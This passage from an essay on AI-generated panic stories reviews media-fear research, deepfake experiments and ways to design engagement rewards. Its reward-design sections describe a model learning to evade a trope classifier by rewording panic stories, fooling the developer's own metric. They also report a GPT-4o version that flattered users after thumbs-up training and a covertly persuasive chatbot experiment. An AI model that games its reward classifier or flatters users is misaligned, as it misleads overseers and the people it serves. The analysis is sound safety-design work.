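Activists also supply material to people who only want views. ISD found that the Sri Lankan network had reused a photograph of a "White lives built Britain" banner from Patriotic Alternative, a white nationalist movement. Someone who believed in the slogan presumably made the banner, but a page that sometimes praised immigration could still copy it. A story may therefore begin with ideology and spread because strangers thousands of miles away earn money by repeating it.

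There is less evidence of state backing. Khan has blamed Russia and China for some of the AI content about London's decline, but his accusation alone doesn't prove their involvement. Before the 2024 British election, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism found six Facebook pages, run from Nigeria, that targeted voters on both the left and the right and pushed an anti-Ukraine message. In its report *Anti-Ukraine Facebook network targeting UK voters on left and right* (2024), experts said these tactics were typical of Russian influence operations. Targeting both sides is weak evidence of a state's involvement, since the Vietnamese network also used opposing politicians and did so for advertising money. The message about Ukraine is stronger evidence, because a producer who only wanted clicks had little reason to stick to it.

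Politicians and the press can also create the demand. In 2024, while running for president, Donald Trump repeated a false story that Haitian migrants in Ohio were eating people's pets. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2024) found online sellers offering T-shirts that referred to it. Trump had already told the whole country this story about frightening outsiders, so the sellers didn't have to test dozens of stories to find one.

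The same could be true of the British pages. In an Ipsos poll in September 2025, concern about immigration was at its highest level in a decade. When the fuel posts appeared the following spring, the Conservatives and Reform UK were campaigning for more drilling in the North Sea. A student who begins each day by asking a chatbot for trending news will mostly make videos about whatever politicians and journalists are already discussing. This seems to explain the choice of subject better than view counts do. View counts may matter more for which version of a subject a producer repeats, but none of these investigations compares hostile and friendly versions from the same page.

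Politicians sometimes respond to the pages too. A Reform UK councillor commented "I've been saying it for ages" on one of the Sri Lankan network's AI-generated pictures, of a man in a T-shirt with a slogan on it. The page's owner saw the comment as another sign that the picture had worked.

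## Do generated panic stories make people afraid?

We can't tell from the Reform councillor's comment whether the AI-generated picture made the councillor more afraid, and views and likes don't measure fear either. Television researchers have dealt with this problem since the 1970s, and their work gives some idea of how much years of frightening stories might affect people's fear.

### Television and the mean world

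George Gerbner, an American communication researcher, argued that television gradually changes what viewers think the world is like, an idea known as cultivation theory. His team examined years of programmes and found violence throughout them. *Cultivation Theory* (Callanan and Rosenberger, 2017) reports that the team also found heavy viewers were more likely to fear crime, overestimate how common it was and distrust other people, an outlook Gerbner described as a "mean world" view. According to Prison Legal News' *Scared Witless*, Gerbner defined heavy viewers as people who watched more than four hours a day and light viewers as those who watched less than two.

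Gerbner's theory is about patterns that repeat across most programmes, so it doesn't predict that one video about a kidnapping ring will frighten anybody much. It is more relevant to someone whose feed shows such videos every day for years.

*Television, Continuity, and Change* (Hermann, Morgan and Shanahan, 2021) combined 3,842 results from 406 samples and found an average correlation of 0.107 between television viewing and the kind of beliefs Gerbner described. The square of a correlation is the share of the variation it accounts for, here about 1.1%. An earlier analysis by Morgan and Shanahan found an average correlation of 0.09, or about 0.8% of the variation.

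These percentages may make the effect sound smaller than it is. Suppose half of a population watches a lot of television and half is afraid of crime. A correlation of 0.107 would then mean that about 55% of heavy viewers are afraid, compared with 45% of light viewers. But the true average effect may be smaller, because Hermann and colleagues found larger effects in smaller samples, which can happen when small studies that find nothing go unpublished.

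A correlation also doesn't show that television causes the fear. The sociologist Michael Hughes argued in 1980 that something else could explain both the viewing and the fear. For example, people who are out of work and live in a rough neighbourhood may have more time to watch television and more reason to worry about crime. Or fear could come first, if frightened people stay at home and watch television. McGraw Hill's *Cultivation Analysis* gives the theorists' reply, which is to ask where that fear came from. This isn't a very good reply, since the fear could have come from a burglary or a talk with a neighbour.

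### Crime news and fear

Hermann and colleagues found that fear correlated more strongly with total television viewing than with viewing of particular genres. That fits Gerbner's theory, which is about television as a whole. It is harder to reconcile with the view that crime stories in particular make people afraid, because we might then expect people who watch a lot of crime programmes to be especially fearful.

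Research on local news gives more support to that idea. *Television News and the Cultivation of Fear of Crime* used two sets of national survey data and a survey of more than 2,300 people in Philadelphia. People who watched local television news were more afraid of crime, regardless of the local crime rate. Dangerous neighbourhoods are therefore less likely to explain the link, but frightened people could still be choosing to watch more news.

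Italy's switch from analogue to digital television, made one region at a time between 2008 and 2012, helps with that problem. The number of free national channels rose from about seven to more than 50 within days, and the six main channels' share of viewing fell from 82% to 60% over the four years. Those six had carried about twice as many crime stories as their independent rival, LA7. Mastrorocco and Minale (2018), in *News Media and Crime Perceptions*, found that after the switch, people aged 50 and over were about 8.3% less likely to name crime as one of the country's three main problems. The answers of younger people, who watched less television and used other media more, changed little.

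Frightened viewers didn't choose when their region switched, so this is much better evidence that crime news affects people's views. The new channels also changed what else Italians watched, although Mastrorocco and Minale found no sign that people had lost interest in politics. But the survey question was about the country's problems, and someone can think crime is a serious national problem without being afraid to walk home.

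### The panic of 1938

On 30 October 1938 CBS radio broadcast Orson Welles's version of *The War of the Worlds*, which presented a Martian invasion as news bulletins. Newspapers reported mass hysteria the next day, and the story became a standard example of the power of the media. The psychologist Hadley Cantril then gave it academic support with a study of the panic. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *From Mercury to Mars* (2013) describes his study as the first major commissioned analysis of how an audience responded to a broadcast.

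The panic over the *War of the Worlds* broadcast was mostly a newspaper story. A telephone survey of 5,000 households that evening found that only about 2% had tuned in, and most of those listeners knew it was fiction, according to the Library of Congress (2016). In the Star Tribune's *'War of the Worlds'* (2018), the media scholars Jefferson Pooley and Michael Socolow cite research estimating that fewer than 50 people fled outdoors. They also found that a Long Island newspaper had phoned 50 people that night to check the rumour, and that none of the four who had been listening was upset.

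Socolow told WNYC Studios that nobody has accurate audience figures. Even 2% of a country of 130 million would be about 2.6 million people, so the broadcast could have badly frightened some listeners without causing anything like a mass panic. Newspapers had an incentive to exaggerate because stories about hysterical mobs sold copies, and some media analysts think publishers also wanted to discredit radio, a new competitor.

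Several million views of an AI-made video don't show that several million people were frightened. Some viewers may have laughed or scrolled on after two seconds. Journalists, fact-checkers and researchers benefit from attention to the dangers of AI, which is some reason for caution when they say a video has terrified the public.

### Is London frightening people?

London is the best-documented current case. Over four days, the Centre for Information Resilience (CIR), a British non-profit that investigates disinformation, collected more than 150 posts from five platforms that portrayed the city as in decline. Many of the TikTok videos about immigration were AI-generated. In one, a man plays an arcade game to win a British passport. In others, an interviewer talks to migrants who say they came for free food or gym memberships. Some commenters said they would avoid London or had cancelled a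 holiday there, and others wanted to "take action" against immigration.

The comments are weak evidence for CIR's conclusion that such stories are shaping how people see London, though the conclusion may be true. Most viewers never comment, and those who do may already have disliked the city. CIR also collected the posts because they were about decline, and it didn't measure what viewers thought before or after seeing them.

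Opinion polls at least cover people who don't comment. YouGov's *A narrative that London is unsafe is now common currency* compares its 2026 poll with one from 2014:

| Share who answered "unsafe" | All Britons | Londoners |
|---|---|---|
| London, 2014 | 39% | 21% |
| London, 2026 | 61% | 34% |
| Their own area, 2026 | 11% | 15% |

YouGov reworded the question slightly, from whether London was "safe" to whether it was "a safe place to live", but that probably doesn't explain a 22-point rise. Britons as a whole were almost twice as likely as Londoners to call the city unsafe, and many of them must get their idea of it from the media, politicians or other people.

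London has less recorded violence than its reputation suggests. It had 97 homicides in 2025, down 11%, according to police figures in an Independent article quoted in Briefly's *Most Britons think London is unsafe*. In the year to March 2025, police in London recorded 26.4 violent offences per 1,000 people, compared with 31.9 nationally, according to South West Londoner. But YouGov notes that highly visible thefts have risen sharply. People see phone snatchings much more often than murders, so it would be wrong to dismiss all the worry as a product of social media.

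In a Greater London Authority survey in late 2025, 68% of Londoners felt safe walking alone in their area after dark, rising to 72% in the next results in early 2026. Yet *Sadiq Khan's London is NOT safe, locals admit* (Stevens, 2026) reports a poll for the London School of Economics which found that most Londoners think safety is declining. These results are compatible if people judge their own street by experience and the rest of the city partly by what they hear about it.

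None of this shows how much AI-made videos contributed. The polls are 12 years apart, and some of the rise may have come before anyone could make such videos. Donald Trump and Nigel Farage, the leader of Reform UK, have both described London as dangerous. Answers also varied with political outlook in both polls. In 2026, 85% of Reform UK voters called London unsafe, and in 2014 supporters of Farage's previous party were the most likely to say so. As with television, people who already think the city is dangerous may be more likely to watch and share the videos.

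The reported effect on universities is also uncertain. *Viral disinformation about London safety ‘damaging universities’* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports that an AI-made video of a lecture hall at the fictional "Croydon University" had more than 12 million views on TikTok. The psychologist Sander van der Linden said that parents who think London is unsafe are less likely to want their children to study there, and that this could cost universities money. His warning is plausible, but the article gives no figures for applications or enrolment. Any fall would be hard to attribute to the videos, since fees and visa rules also affect where students go.

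### Do people believe the videos?

Many false posts fool hardly anyone. In *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK*, Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues (2026) assessed 112 items that the British charity Full Fact had checked. Full Fact was certain of AI's involvement in only 33. The researchers judged that 46 of the 112 could contribute to some real harm, such as unrest or lower trust in the police. They judged that the other 66 had little or no such potential, in 24 cases because the evidence suggested that too few people believed them.

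In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) directly measured whether people believed deepfakes, which are realistic fake videos of people saying things they never said. Participants watched one in which a local official admits taking a bribe. Without a warning, 87% judged him guilty because of the video. Among those told beforehand that it was a deepfake, 47% still did. In a later experiment, which used a deepfake of a vegan influencer confessing to eating meat, the same kind of warning reduced the figure from 88% to 56%. About half of the viewers who accepted that the video was fake still relied on it.

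This may be less irrational than it sounds, because both people were fictional. A viewer might have reasoned that the official was guilty within the story, much as we can call a character in a film a murderer. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that they can't rule this out. The groups were also small, and the 47% figure came from a group of only 34 people.

In *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026) ran two larger experiments, each with 1,250 people in Britain. Participants read about a hit-and-run accident with an unknown driver. Most then watched a video of an AI-generated witness accusing a local politician. The video made people more likely to think the politician was guilty, and a deepfake warning only partly reversed this. Even a warning combined with a voiceover about the witness's fraud convictions reduced the video's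 effect by only about half.

Spearing and colleagues suggest that people held on to the accusation because they had no other explanation for the crash. If so, a generated story might be especially persuasive when something bad has really happened and nobody knows who did it. After a child disappears, for instance, a fake witness who blames men in a grey van would offer an answer before the police could. The experiment tested how people come to blame someone, which every panic story with a folk devil depends on, though it didn't involve a missing child.

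In *No easy fix to countering AI-generated visual disinformation*, Weikmann, Tulin and colleagues (2025) tested AI-made pictures on 1,018 people in the Netherlands, comparing AI labels, fact-checkers' labels and notes by other users. Labels had limited effects overall, but users' notes worked best on false pictures about immigration, especially among people with strong anti-migrant views. Those viewers may trust other users more than they trust fact-checkers.

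*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that British adults rated information as less accurate when it had an AI label, but the label had no significant effect on their support for the policy described. Labelling some posts can also make people more likely to believe misleading AI content that has no label, according to research cited in *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026). It also cites evidence that labelled posts can get less engagement, which gives producers a reason to leave the label off, as the maker of the fake murder videos did.

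These experiments measured belief, guilt or political opinion, not fear. *Let's Get Reel* (2026) did measure emotional reactions, to material about international relations presented as a short text, a long text, the long text with AI-made pictures, or an AI-made video. The video did not produce the strongest reactions, so we shouldn't assume that a generated video frightens people more than a written rumour does. Watching realistic AI-made videos may also reduce people's confidence in real ones, as it did in *Seeing Is Not Believing* (2026), an experiment with 100 people. Someone who trusts no video might be less easily frightened by a fake kidnapping video, but might also be less likely to believe a video warning about a real kidnapping.

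### Eight weeks with a biased chatbot

Experiments usually make people watch the video, whereas in everyday life they may never see it. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested how much this difference matters for chatbots. They recruited 3,160 American voters and gave them four weeks to get used to a custom-built chatbot. For the next eight weeks, whenever universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) came up naturally, the chatbot covertly argued against some participants' views on it. Another group used an ordinary version and then had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to persuade them.

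Eight weeks of covert persuasion changed support for a payment of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point, while the open conversation changed it by 21. The 1-point change could easily be due to chance, although a more sensitive scale based on three questions showed a small effect. The chatbot raised the subject in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of participants in the covert group never encountered it. Low exposure doesn't fully explain the difference, because Velez and colleagues estimate that even among people who received the covert arguments, the effect was less than a fifth of that of the open conversation.

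This is a good reason to expect smaller effects in everyday life than in the deepfake experiments. But the result applies only loosely to panic stories. A chatbot has to wait for a suitable moment to mention basic income, while a feed can show a kidnapping video between unrelated posts. The chatbot also argued against what people already thought. A ranking system may send a story about criminal immigrants to people already worried about immigration. Their views have less room to change, but they also have less reason to resist the story.

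Basic income doesn't frighten many people, and the experiment measured political opinions rather than fear. Nobody tuned the chatbot's arguments to hold attention, and participants who received them were slightly less willing to keep using the chatbot. Engagement tuning would tend to favor messages that brought people back, so a tuned panic story might reach far more people than these arguments did. Velez and colleagues measured the 21-point change straight after the conversation, and some of it would probably have faded. In the same researchers' separate test on opinions about social media, the effect shrank by about 40% in three weeks.

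A closer test would divide people into three groups and, for several weeks, add generated panic stories to one group's feeds, ordinary crime reports to another's and stories about dog rescues to the third's. Researchers could then ask participants how many children they think strangers kidnap each year, and whether they let their own children walk to school. The researchers would have to correct the false stories afterwards, but the deepfake experiments suggest that a correction might not fully work.

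### From fear to a moral panic

Even if generated stories frightened a million people, that would meet only the first of the five criteria for a moral panic, which is concern. A million parents could each worry without agreeing on whom to blame or demanding action. In the 1980s, campaigners for missing children turned that kind of worry into a demand for new laws, and the McMartin charges gave television something official to report, which probably made the story more believable.

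There is some evidence that officials respond to changes in public concern. Mastrorocco and Minale report that local spending on police also fell after Italy switched to digital television. They interpret this as politicians reacting to voters who were less worried about crime. However, the centre-right also lost votes in the 2010 elections, so changes in who held office might explain part of the fall.

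Officials may also respond to reports of fear, whether or not many people are afraid. After the 1938 broadcast, the American radio regulator announced an investigation and a congressman promised a bill to control such programmes, according to Freethink. Similarly, exaggerated reports of frightened viewers could lead to laws on AI-made videos before anyone has measured the videos' effect.

London already has campaigners and politicians who promote the story. CIR found that the leader of the far-right party Britain First and one of its founders had shared posts blaming immigrants for the city's decline. On the other side, the mayor has launched a campaign against "hate and disinformation". YouGov asked people whether London was safe, not who was to blame, so we can't tell from its poll whether respondents agree on a folk devil. Whether the concern is disproportionate depends partly on whether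 we compare it with murders or stolen phones. We also can't tell whether it has flared up and died down, as moral panics tend to do, because we have only two polls, 12 years apart.

The authorities have also responded differently to some recent scares. In the 1980s the police arrested teachers accused of satanic abuse. After the Cat in the Hat threats and the Romanian ambulance attack, the authorities did not treat the frightening stories as true, and acted against people who had allegedly spread them or acted on them. A scare may be less likely to last for years, as the McMartin case did, if no prosecutor brings charges based on the story.

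## How should rewards built on engagement be designed?

Nobody knows how much generated panic stories frighten people, but a developer who trains a model on engagement still has to choose a reward. Training on clicks alone can change a model's writing a great deal. In *From What Works to Why It Works*, ordinary tuning on headline tests raised the share of generated headlines containing the word "shocking" from 0.7% to 43.7%. Sudhir's slides on this research also report that clickbait phrases became 10 to 25 times as common and that rarer words disappeared. The tests came from Upworthy, where changing the wording usually had only a small effect on clicks, so the model probably exaggerated a fairly mild preference. A panic trope that readers mildly prefer could spread in the same way, although "shocking" is not itself a panic trope.

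### Asking people what they wanted

A developer can base the reward on survey answers instead of clicks. Some users see a short survey under a post, asking, for example, whether it was worth their time. The developer trains a second model on their answers to predict how other users would respond, and uses its predictions as the reward.

People's stated preferences often differ from their clicks, as Milli and colleagues found on Twitter. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults arranged news feeds by what they said they wanted. These feeds differed from an engagement-maximising feed even more than a random feed did.

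*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) collects evidence from a workshop with staff from seven large platforms. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook ranked political posts partly by whether it predicted users would call them worth their time, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. Such predictions can be poor, though, and one platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 with people's real answers, which accounts for only 4% of the variation. The wording of the survey question also matters, since people may like a post without thinking it is good for the world.

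Stated preferences can still reward panic stories, because a frightened parent may sincerely say that a false kidnapping warning was worth reading. The developer could ask her again a week later, after telling her that nearly all the missing children had come home. Her second answer would measure regret, but fewer people would respond and training would have to wait for them. Nobody seems to have tried this on panic stories. Thumbs-up ratings, which are also stated preferences, probably helped make the April 2025 version of GPT-4o flatter users.

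### Approval across opposed groups

Another option is to reward only what people on different sides approve of. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025), a paper on work with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, describes a simple version that scores a statement by its lowest approval rate in any group. If 80% of one party's supporters and 10% of the other's approve of a post, it scores 10%. A post that 45% of each side approve of scores 45% and ranks higher, even though both posts average 45% approval if the groups are equally large.

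Community Notes, the system in which X's users write and rate corrections to posts, uses a more elaborate formula that dates from *Birdwatch* (2022):

predicted rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's position × note's position)

The system works out the positions from past ratings, and they mostly match the political left and right. If a note is at +0.3, a rater at +1 should like it 0.3 more than usual and a rater at −1 should like it 0.3 less. The last term accounts for this partisan support, so that support doesn't count towards the note's helpfulness, which largely determines whether X shows the note.

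*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed using the helpfulness term to reward a model that writes notes. X has since done something similar. In *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) describe X's own AI writer, which includes a version of Grok trained on what raters had found helpful. In June 2026 it wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that X showed widely. The researchers work for X, but the ratings are public and X's users still decide which notes appear.

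*AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) reports similar results from an outside test. Li and Bakker ran their own AI writer on X for three months and compared 1,614 of its notes with 1,332 human ones, using 108,169 ratings. On a scale from 0 to 1, neutral and left-leaning raters scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher than the human notes, but right-leaning raters scored them only about 0.01 higher. Raters also tended to describe the AI notes as less biased and better sourced. Li and Bakker did not train their writer on ratings, so the result shows only that sober AI writing can win approval from both sides.

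Rewarding cross-group approval should discourage stories that make a folk devil of a rival party. It protects much less against stories about an enemy both sides fear, because Democrats and Republicans can both believe in a ring of kidnappers. *Bridging Systems* (2023) makes the general point that agreement can form around harmful opinions, and adds that people may use fake accounts to imitate agreement.

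The choice of groups matters as well. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, refitted the Community Notes formula to 212.9 million ratings and found a second line of disagreement, which they interpret as trust in institutions. Among heavily rated notes that barely divided left from right, X had published 71.5% of those that also caused little disagreement on the second line, but only 11.7% of those that caused the most. Some of the unpublished notes may have been less helpful. Still, if a correction to the Marsh County post relied on the sheriff's records, it could easily fail because many raters distrust the sheriff.

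### A penalty for panic tropes

A developer can also keep clicks as the reward and subtract something for panic tropes:

reward = click rate − λ × number of tropes

The number λ (lambda) sets how much each trope lowers the reward. Suppose the invented Marsh County post, which has all six tropes, gets a click rate of 6%. A sober draft reads, "Police in Marsh County have had 41 reports of missing children since June. Thirty-eight were teenagers who came home within a week." It has one trope, the innocent victim, and gets a click rate of 5%.

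| λ, in percentage points per trope | Panic draft | Sober draft | Higher reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 5.0 | Panic |
| 0.1 | 5.4 | 4.9 | Panic |
| 0.2 | 4.8 | 4.8 | Tie |
| 0.3 | 4.2 | 4.7 | Sober |

The choice reverses at λ = 0.2, which is the difference in click rates (1 point) divided by the difference in the number of tropes (5). If the panic draft had a click rate of 8%, the threshold would rise to 0.6. A penalty large enough for the average panic story can therefore be too small for the few that attract the most clicks.

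Developers already combine rewards in roughly this way. When Han and colleagues trained a chatbot on heart reactions, they left hostile examples in the data and relied on a separate safety reward to offset them, but safety scores still fell.

### A system for rewriting headlines

Aperstein, Halifa and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-guided headline rewriting for clickability enhancement without clickbait*, apply a penalty while a model writes, without retraining it. At each step, the system scores every possible next word or part of a word:

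score = log of the original model's probability + λpos × engagement score − λneg × clickbait score

Raising λpos makes the headline more attractive, and raising λneg reduces clickbait. Aperstein and colleagues argue that attractive headlines and clickbait differ only in degree. They list ten devices, each with an acceptable and an excessive form. Emphasis, for example, is acceptable if it matches the importance of the event and excessive if it goes beyond what the article supports.

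The two scorers were trained on neutral Reuters headlines and a clickbait version of each, which GPT-4o-mini wrote using up to three of the devices. The training data included unfinished headlines as well as complete ones, because the scorers have to guide the model while it is still writing. The clickbait scorer separated clickbait from neutral headlines almost perfectly, scoring above 0.99 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But all the clickbait came from one model following instructions, so real clickbait would probably be harder to recognise.

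The evidence on the rewriting itself consists of five headlines, each rewritten without the penalty (λneg = 0) and with it (λneg = 1). Nobody rated the results or measured clicks. Aperstein and colleagues consider the versions with the penalty more restrained and more faithful, but some of them look worse. With the penalty, the system rewrote a plain headline about a government rift over encryption as "Behind Closed Doors: The Apple Case Reveals a Deepening Divide Over Encryption Secrets". The version without the penalty didn't mention closed doors or secrets. The penalised version of a headline about a Pentagon contract left out the $450 million figure and included a question about what the deal would cost taxpayers.

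A likely reason is that both scorers use only the headline, not the article. They can detect a dramatic style, but not whether the drama is justified. They can't distinguish the true report that police in Florida had found 163 missing children from the false claim that three men had kidnapped them all.

### True warnings use the same tropes

The main objection to penalising tropes is that it would also penalise accurate reports. An accurate report that a diocese had protected abusive priests can contain every trope except the inflated number, so it would lose as much reward as a false story with the same five tropes. A warning about a product whose dangers the manufacturer had covered up would have much the same problem.

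A classifier meant to penalise panic stories could penalise more true warnings than panic stories. Suppose 10,000 posts include 100 panic stories and 200 true warnings. A classifier that flags 90% of the panic stories and 60% of the true warnings would penalise 90 panic stories and 120 true warnings. Its developer might not notice, because once a model had learned to avoid such warnings, there would be no deleted posts for anyone to complain about.

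The alternative is to penalise unsupported claims about how many people a threat has harmed, how typical a case is, or how fast the problem is growing. The table compares a penalty of 0.3 points per trope with a penalty of 1.5 points per unsupported claim.

| Draft | Click rate | Tropes | Unsupported claims | Reward with trope penalty | Reward with claim penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marsh County panic post | 6% | 6 | 1 | 4.2 | 4.5 |
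| Sober Marsh County post | 5% | 1 | 0 | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| Accurate report on the diocese | 6% | 5 | 0 | 4.5 | 6.0 |

Both penalties put the sober post ahead of the panic post. Only the claim penalty lets the accurate report keep its full reward.

Checking claims is harder than counting tropes, however. In the panic post, only the implication that all 41 children were kidnapped is false. A developer could ask a sample of readers how many kidnappings they think the post describes and compare their answers with the record. A story without figures could still pass such a check. "The men in the grey vans don't work alone" contains no claim about proportion, so the check would also have to cover claims about culprits and networks.

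The record can be wrong, particularly when the institution accused of hiding the harm also keeps the files. Before any inquiry or trial, a true claim that a diocese had concealed dozens of cases would have looked unsupported. So while a claim that the evidence contradicts should receive the full penalty, an unconfirmed one could avoid it if the draft makes clear who is making the accusation and what nobody has yet established. This rule would still let some false accusations through, but it seems better than teaching a model to ignore every victim whom the authorities have not believed.

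### Requiring a source

Claims are easier to check if the model has to cite evidence. Miller and colleagues describe how X does this for AI-written notes. Before a new AI writer can publish notes for users to rate, at least 95% of its last 50 notes must contain links that work. X's own writer can decline to write a note when it can't find good enough sources. For posts with pictures or video, another model compares screenshots of the post with screenshots of the cited pages. If a note says someone took a video out of context, the source has to show exactly the same video.

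Raters seem to value sources. Andreou and Sirivianos cite research in which notes with an external link had 2.33 times the odds of being judged helpful, while links to highly partisan sources made notes seem less helpful.

But a working link can lead to a bad source. In the 1980s a writer could have supported the satanic story with a bestselling memoir, a police seminar handout and a television special, all of which repeated unverified claims. A useful rule would require evidence close to the event, such as a court record or a survey with a published method, and would count ten articles that repeat one campaigner's estimate as a single source. A strict version would also exclude people whose only evidence is their own experience, so the rule on unconfirmed accusations is still necessary.

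### How a model learns to evade a classifier

Any penalty that depends on a classifier rewards the model for exploiting the classifier's mistakes, even if it does so unintentionally. The model produces many drafts during training, and panic stories that the classifier misses keep their full reward, so similar drafts become more likely. For instance, the model might replace "a secret ring" with "certain families who look after each other".

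Suppose 1% of a model's posts are panic stories, which have a click rate of 6%, compared with 5% for other posts. The reward is the click rate, minus two percentage points for the 90% of panic stories that the classifier catches. β, the number in the tuning formula that limits how far the model changes, is 0.0025. After tuning, the panic stories that the classifier catches fall from 0.9% of output to about 0.02%, but those it misses rise from 0.1% to about 5.2%, so the total is more than five times as high as before. A developer who measures progress with the same classifier would think that panic stories had almost vanished.

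Filtering led the booking chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained to replace one harmful habit with another. Retraining the classifier on new examples helps for a while, but the model can then learn to exploit new gaps. Developers should therefore evaluate the final model with human scorers or a second classifier not used in training.

### Limiting how far tuning can go

A larger β keeps the tuned model closer to the original, but it restrains every kind of change. In the earlier example without animal videos, the rise in panic stories from 1% to 7% of output corresponds to a distance of about 0.08 in the tuning formula. Raising the share of headlines with "I" or "my" from 50% to 70% produces about the same distance. The formula therefore penalizes a sevenfold increase in panic stories about as much as a harmless change of style. A developer could cap the trope rate at, say, one and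 a half times the original rate and increase the penalty until the model stays under the cap. Capping unsupported claims instead would suppress fewer true warnings.

Wang, Sudhir and Zhou (2026), in *Why it Works*, restrain the model differently. They prompt a language model to explain why one headline beat another, test its explanations against further results and use those the results support to guide the tuning. According to Sudhir's slides, this kept the model's vocabulary richer than ordinary tuning did. Human judges preferred the headlines, and the method performed well with a quarter of the test data.

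The method is promising for avoiding a tic such as "shocking", which crudely imitates what readers liked, but it would not necessarily prevent panic stories. If blaming a hidden group really does get headlines more clicks, that explanation would pass the test and the model would learn to apply it more skilfully.

### What feeds lose when they aim for something else

Companies may reject any of these rewards if they expect to lose users. Field trials on feeds give some idea of how large that loss might be, although the trials rearranged or removed existing posts and did not change how a model writes.

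Kalra (2025), in *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, replaced personalised feeds with random posts for about two million users of an Indian video platform and left the feeds of another six million unchanged. The study defined "toxic" posts as political posts that abused or threatened Muslims. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, used a browser extension to test five new ranking systems on Facebook, Reddit and X over six months, with 9,386 American participants. Grüning and Katsaros (2026), in *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior*, report two trials. In the stronger one, the neighbourhood platform Nextdoor stopped showing 50,000 users the posts that a classifier had scored as offensive, and compared these users with 50,000 others.

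| Trial | Effect on the target | Effect on use |
|---|---|---|
| Kalra | Views of toxic posts down 27% | Time on the platform down 35% |
| Stray and colleagues, average of five systems | Hostility between parties down 0.027 standard deviations | Facebook down 0.37 minutes a day, Reddit down 0.2, X up 0.32 |
| Grüning and Katsaros | Views of offensive posts down 95% | No significant change in visits, ad views or posting |

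The Indian platform lost a lot of advertising revenue because a random feed removes everything a user likes along with the toxic posts. For each rupee of revenue lost, exposure fell by about 2.5 toxic posts per user. Users who had seen the least toxic material saw slightly more of it. Those who had seen the most used the platform less and reported spending more time on other apps. People were also 18% more likely to share a toxic post when they saw one.

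Nextdoor's filter barely reduced engagement, but it also removed very little. Before the trial, the classifier rated only about one in 1,700 viewed posts as offensive. The filter did not reduce the number of offensive posts people wrote, perhaps because nobody told them their posts were hidden. If panic stories are rare, the effect of penalizing them on engagement would probably be closer to that of this filter than to that of a random feed. The penalty would reduce engagement more on a page that depends on such stories.

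The five systems in the American trial had mixed results. The one that added news from reliable outlets reduced hostility by 0.044 standard deviations, but participants reported worse experiences. The system closest to cross-group approval used a language model to select political posts that both Republicans and Democrats were likely to value. It reduced time on X and had no clear effect on hostility by itself. The trial covered only desktop computers. Too few people had the new feeds to give writers a reason to change what they posted.

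Other results also suggest that the amount of engagement lost by changing a feed varies. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, found no significant change in engagement when they moved hostile political posts down the feed on X. In a simulation, *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) estimated that chronological feeds would reduce retweets by 1.5 per user on average but increase them in about a third of months.

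Short tests can overstate how much engagement is lost by penalizing low-quality content. Cunningham and colleagues report that Facebook removed several quality rules, including its penalty for clickbait, from a random group of users' feeds. After a month these users viewed about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than other users. When YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos, watch time fell by 0.5% in three weeks but had more than recovered after three months. A company that looked only at the first month would probably have dropped either penalty.

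### Paying producers for something else

Changing a model's reward has no effect on producers who choose the prompts and copy whatever earns money. Their reward is the platform's payments. Meta pays based on views and engagement, but a platform could pay less for those and more for posts that pass a check.

X's rules for AI note writers show how this might work, although X rewards them with permission to write more notes rather than money. Miller and colleagues define a writer's hit rate as the number of notes that raters accept minus the number they reject, divided by all the notes that have had a fair chance. A writer with a hit rate of 10% may submit 50 notes a day, and one with 20% may submit 500. Human writers would average only about 1.4% on this measure. Rejected notes lower the hit rate, so writers have little reason to flood the site with drafts.

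For a producer on Facebook, the size of the penalty matters as much as the rule. Suppose a false panic video earns $120 and a sober one earns $100. If the platform checks one video in ten and only takes back what a false one earned, the panic video still brings in $108 on average. To make the two equally profitable, the platform would also have to fine the producer $80 for each false video it caught.

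A fine for false claims may not matter to a producer who expects to lose the account anyway. Other producers get only part of their income from the platform, because they also sell courses, send readers to their own websites or work for a political party. The fine could also deter honest producers from making serious accusations, unless they can appeal to someone who looks at the evidence.

### A test before release

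Whichever reward a developer chooses, they can check the model for panic stories before releasing it, starting with a fixed set of prompts. Most should ask for ordinary posts, such as local news, because a request for a kidnapping warning invites a panic story. Some should describe invented places and disputes, like the island with the fishing-net dye, to test whether the structure of a panic story appears with new content. If the model will have access to users' histories, some prompts should also include notes about a worried parent or an angry voter.

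Next, the developer would tune several copies of the model for engagement, each at a different strength, and one copy on clicks assigned at random. The random copy would show how much tuning changes the writing without any audience preference to learn. Scorers would judge about 2,300 posts from each copy without knowing which copy produced them.

Several strengths are necessary because a mild version can look harmless. With the click rates from the first example of the tuning formula, the test would be expected to produce roughly these results:

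| Tuning | Average click rate | Panic stories | Number in 2,300 posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.01% | 1% | 23 |
| β = 0.01 | 5.03% | 2.7% | 61 |
| β = 0.005 | 5.07% | 7% | 160 |
| β = 0.0025 | 5.36% | 36% | 818 |

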